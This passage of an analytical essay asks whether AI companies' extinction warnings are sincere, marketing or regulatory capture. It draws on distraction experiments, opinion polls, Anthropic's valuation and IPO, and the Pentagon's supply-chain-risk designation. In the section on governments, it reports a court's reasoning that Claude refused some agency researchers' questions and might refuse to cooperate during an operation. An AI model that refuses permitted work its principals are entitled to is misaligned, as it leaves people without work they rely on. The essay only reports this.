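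Amodei's November principles would burden Anthropic heavily. Regulators could stop a company from training or using a model too dangerous for its safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic says that Claude already leads 26 per cent of its research and development, so the wait would reduce one of its main advantages over companies further behind. A firm that wanted rules only to hurt smaller competitors would be unlikely to propose this one. But Anthropic could propose it knowing that President Trump opposed a slowdown and that Congress might never pass it.

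OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and Brockman wanted a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which companies could raise as their safeguards improved. UA.News points out that they did not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is difficult to tell what OpenAI would give up under a limit that nobody has to enforce.

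The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that any of this is capture. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important. This is a good reason to expect that Anthropic and OpenAI won't get exactly the rules they want, but it isn't evidence of which rules they want. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and leaves regulators to decide where that begins. A low threshold would make small companies and developers of open models pay for audits and evaluators that Anthropic can easily afford, while a high one would put most of the burden on Anthropic and a few companies like it. Anthropic's lobbyists will have to take a side on the threshold when Congress writes the definition.

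## How audiences and governments respond to the warnings

Theories that explain a high p(doom) as marketing, regulatory capture or distraction all assume that warnings benefit the speaker. Anthropic's warnings, for example, will help its lobbyists in Congress if they have frightened voters, but hurt them if they have annoyed the White House. Researchers have tested the distraction theory in experiments, but the evidence on the other two comes mostly from polls, valuations and court cases, where it is much harder to tell what caused what.

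### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

According to the distraction theory, talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

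Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in similar prose.

People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall. It rose slightly in the first study. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction theory predicts, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The drop did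 not reappear in the third and largest study, where participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

A survey respondent can rate both AI catastrophe and present harms as serious, but a parliamentary committee with ten hours to spend on AI has to divide them between the two. Kayser-Bril criticizes politicians, pointing out that the European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk never mentioned the collapse of society, which Ursula von der Leyen was warning about two years later. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction theory but leave open the effects on funding and regulators' attention.

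*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains the order of events more simply. ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper also questions whether concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms, since rules against present harms may also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Von der Leyen's position has since changed. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report, in September 2026 she backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models and promised talks with the leading laboratories and international cooperation on testing.

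Hoes and Gilardi had participants read news headlines, not a company's warning about its own product. They also didn't ask whether such a warning would make anyone trust the company more or buy its products, so their results provide little evidence for or against the marketing theory.

Another experiment bears on regulatory capture. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not moved the public to sustained political action, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to picture themselves in the story. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when a message describes harms closer to home, such as job loss or poor mental health. They work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in finding out which message works. If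 they are right, warning of extinction is a poor way for a company to get voters to demand strict rules for its rivals, but a better way to look responsible without facing much public pressure.

### What the public made of the numbers

Many Americans already feared that AI could end humanity before Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a poll from October 2025, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes one from the early summer. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers a third poll, which the research firm Public First ran for Politico in the week after Coxon resigned.

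| Pollster and date | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 American adults | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI |
| Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 American adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |

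The first two polls differ by 26 points, although both were taken before the alarm. Differences in wording and sample probably explain much of the gap. For the same reason, subtracting either figure from September's 63 per cent wouldn't show how many people changed their minds because of the alarm.

The 63 per cent consists of 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk, 20 per cent who saw a significant one, and 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Someone who accepted Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent could reasonably have chosen "moderate" or "significant". About one American in six therefore claimed to be far more pessimistic than the researcher whose warning had made the news. Some of them were probably expressing dislike of AI, just as partisans express their political loyalties when they answer questions about unemployment. Talking Points Memo's *AI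 Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* interprets the poll as a sign of how deep the hostility to AI has become. Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax reports that between 55 and 65 per cent in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, and that about half wanted to pause work on more powerful models.

A better way to measure the effect of the alarm is to ask the same question before and after it. Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who said yes rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the four days to 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly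 four points, so the alarm may not have changed how people answered.

Public opinion was also turning against AI before September. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Axios attributed this earlier shift to jobs, power bills and data centres.

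Concern about extinction has grown mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If the warnings were the only cause, we might expect concern to have risen in both groups. Perhaps each group is also listening to its own politicians, since President Trump supports rapid development and Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence.

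Fear has not stopped people from using AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using it more even as their views of it soured. In the YouGov survey of October 2025, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The belief in extinction also seems to affect few people's politics. In Jain's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but only about one in thirteen of them put AI among their two most important issues. Most of those who expect extinction seem to hold that belief much as critics say the executives do, sincerely enough but without acting on it.

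People did want AI companies restrained. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good, while 13 per cent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. This is close to Amodei's position, but the polls don't show that he persuaded people, since in March 74 per cent had already told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

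The companies as a group have not earned much trust by warning people. Anthropic might still have gained trust relative to its competitors, but the answers might not show it because most of these questions were about AI companies in general.

### Investors

Anthropic's shares did not trade until 19 November 2026, so reported valuations are the best available evidence of how investors reacted to Coxon's resignation. Axios had mentioned a valuation of $2 trillion in the week of the resignation. In early October some investors were still willing to value the company at that figure, according to Világgazdaság's *Megroppantak az MI-részvények, befékeztek a befektetők* (2026), a Hungarian account of Bloomberg's reporting. After a month of headlines about extinction, the valuation had not visibly changed.

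Anthropic's valuation then fell quickly. The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade* reports that the company was considering a target of $1.5 trillion, and attributes the fall to slowing revenue growth and fears of an AI bubble. By November investors were talking about $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. AI shares were collapsing, the Nasdaq 100 index had lost 6.4 per cent in one day, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had made tighter control of data centres more likely. OpenAI, which was raising money privately, had also reportedly come down from $1.4 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Since both companies were affected, Anthropic's warnings probably had little to do with the fall, though OpenAI had frightening news that summer too.

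Demand then recovered, and by the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as it was selling, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. The company charged $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 it had planned, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes investors who worried about the cost of computing power, not extinction. When the shares dropped 8.5 per cent in a single day later that month, Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* concluded that the warning was not the reason. The Nasdaq 100 had lost 14 per cent in a month, and investors were worried about spending on AI.

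Investors who bought the shares may still have believed the warning in the prospectus. Suppose an investor expects that, if humanity survives, Anthropic's shares will double over ten years and government bonds will grow by half. A 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces the expected value of both by a tenth, so she still prefers the shares. She has a reason to avoid Anthropic in particular only if she expects the warning to lead to regulation, lawsuits or lost customers, or expects a smaller disaster to ruin the company.

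Business Standard compares Anthropic's warning to a free option. If Anthropic succeeds, the statement becomes part of its legend, and if it disappoints, its founders can say they stayed true to their philosophy. The newspaper adds that Google, Amazon and Facebook also made grand statements when they sold shares. But it chose only companies that later succeeded, and a fair test would include those that made similar statements and failed.

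Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release is the best case for the marketing theory. In May, investors valued the company at $965 billion. Saying that a model is too good at hacking to release also advertises its abilities, and investors may have been paying for those. Yet they would have learned about the model's abilities from tests and early customers anyway, and Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast. To isolate the effect of the warning, we would need a company with an equally capable model and equally fast growth that said nothing about danger. The warning may have attracted capital, but Anthropic told investors that the restriction may also have cost it revenue in the short term.

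### Governments

The federal government has punished Anthropic severely, but over a dispute about military contracts. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Claude too.

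These penalties came six months before Hubinger's post, so the September alarm can't have caused them. They were partly about a contract and partly a response to Anthropic's public statements, which concerned how AI should be used and not the probability of extinction. In August a federal court in California threw out one of the two designations, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for those statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

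An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to a law firm's analysis, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges did not need to find any bad motive. It was enough that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during a real operation. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before giving reasons for it. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed a rehearing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed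 Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant one.

Officials responded directly to the extinction warning in September, but mostly with words. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop" and said that markets, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the dangers. The Next Web reports that he also said the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The department had begun that move before the warning, under the March decision. Michael was also speaking for one side of a lawsuit, so he had a reason to belittle his opponent's staff. The share sale that David Sacks had wanted to stop went ahead two months later.

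The warning also won Anthropic some attention in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan used it to promote the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create oversight of advanced models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". But other politicians used the same warning to promote bills that would pause advanced AI development, which Amodei opposes. If Anthropic was trying to frighten Congress into passing rules that suited it, the warning also helped people who wanted to stop its main business. The Straits Times saw little chance of quick action from the House, which was in recess until November. California had passed SB 53, the kind of transparency law Anthropic wanted, the year before.

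The technology itself can also bring political gains and losses. The seventeen former officials noted that the Pentagon remained interested in Claude Mythos for its hacking abilities, even while excluding the company that made it.

### What results can tell us about motives

A warning's sincerity has to be judged by what the speaker expected to happen when he gave it, rather than by its results. A warning that hurt Anthropic in Washington may have been meant to help the company and misjudged the reaction. One that helped it raise money may still have been honest, just as a doctor can gain patients by being frank without having been frank for that purpose.

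The later warnings are slightly better evidence of whether the company was sincere, because by then it knew something about the response. When Hubinger and Amodei spoke out in September 2026, the White House had already accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and cut it off from federal work. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere company would go on warning after that with probability 0.8, and an insincere one, which might decide to keep quiet for a while, with probability 0.5. Someone who started at even odds should then be about 62 per cent confident that the company was sincere.

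The 0.5 is the weak point, because Anthropic had also learned by September that investors would value it at nearly $1 trillion after it had called its own model too dangerous to release. A company that cared only about money might have decided that investors mattered more than the White House and kept issuing warnings as readily as a sincere company would.
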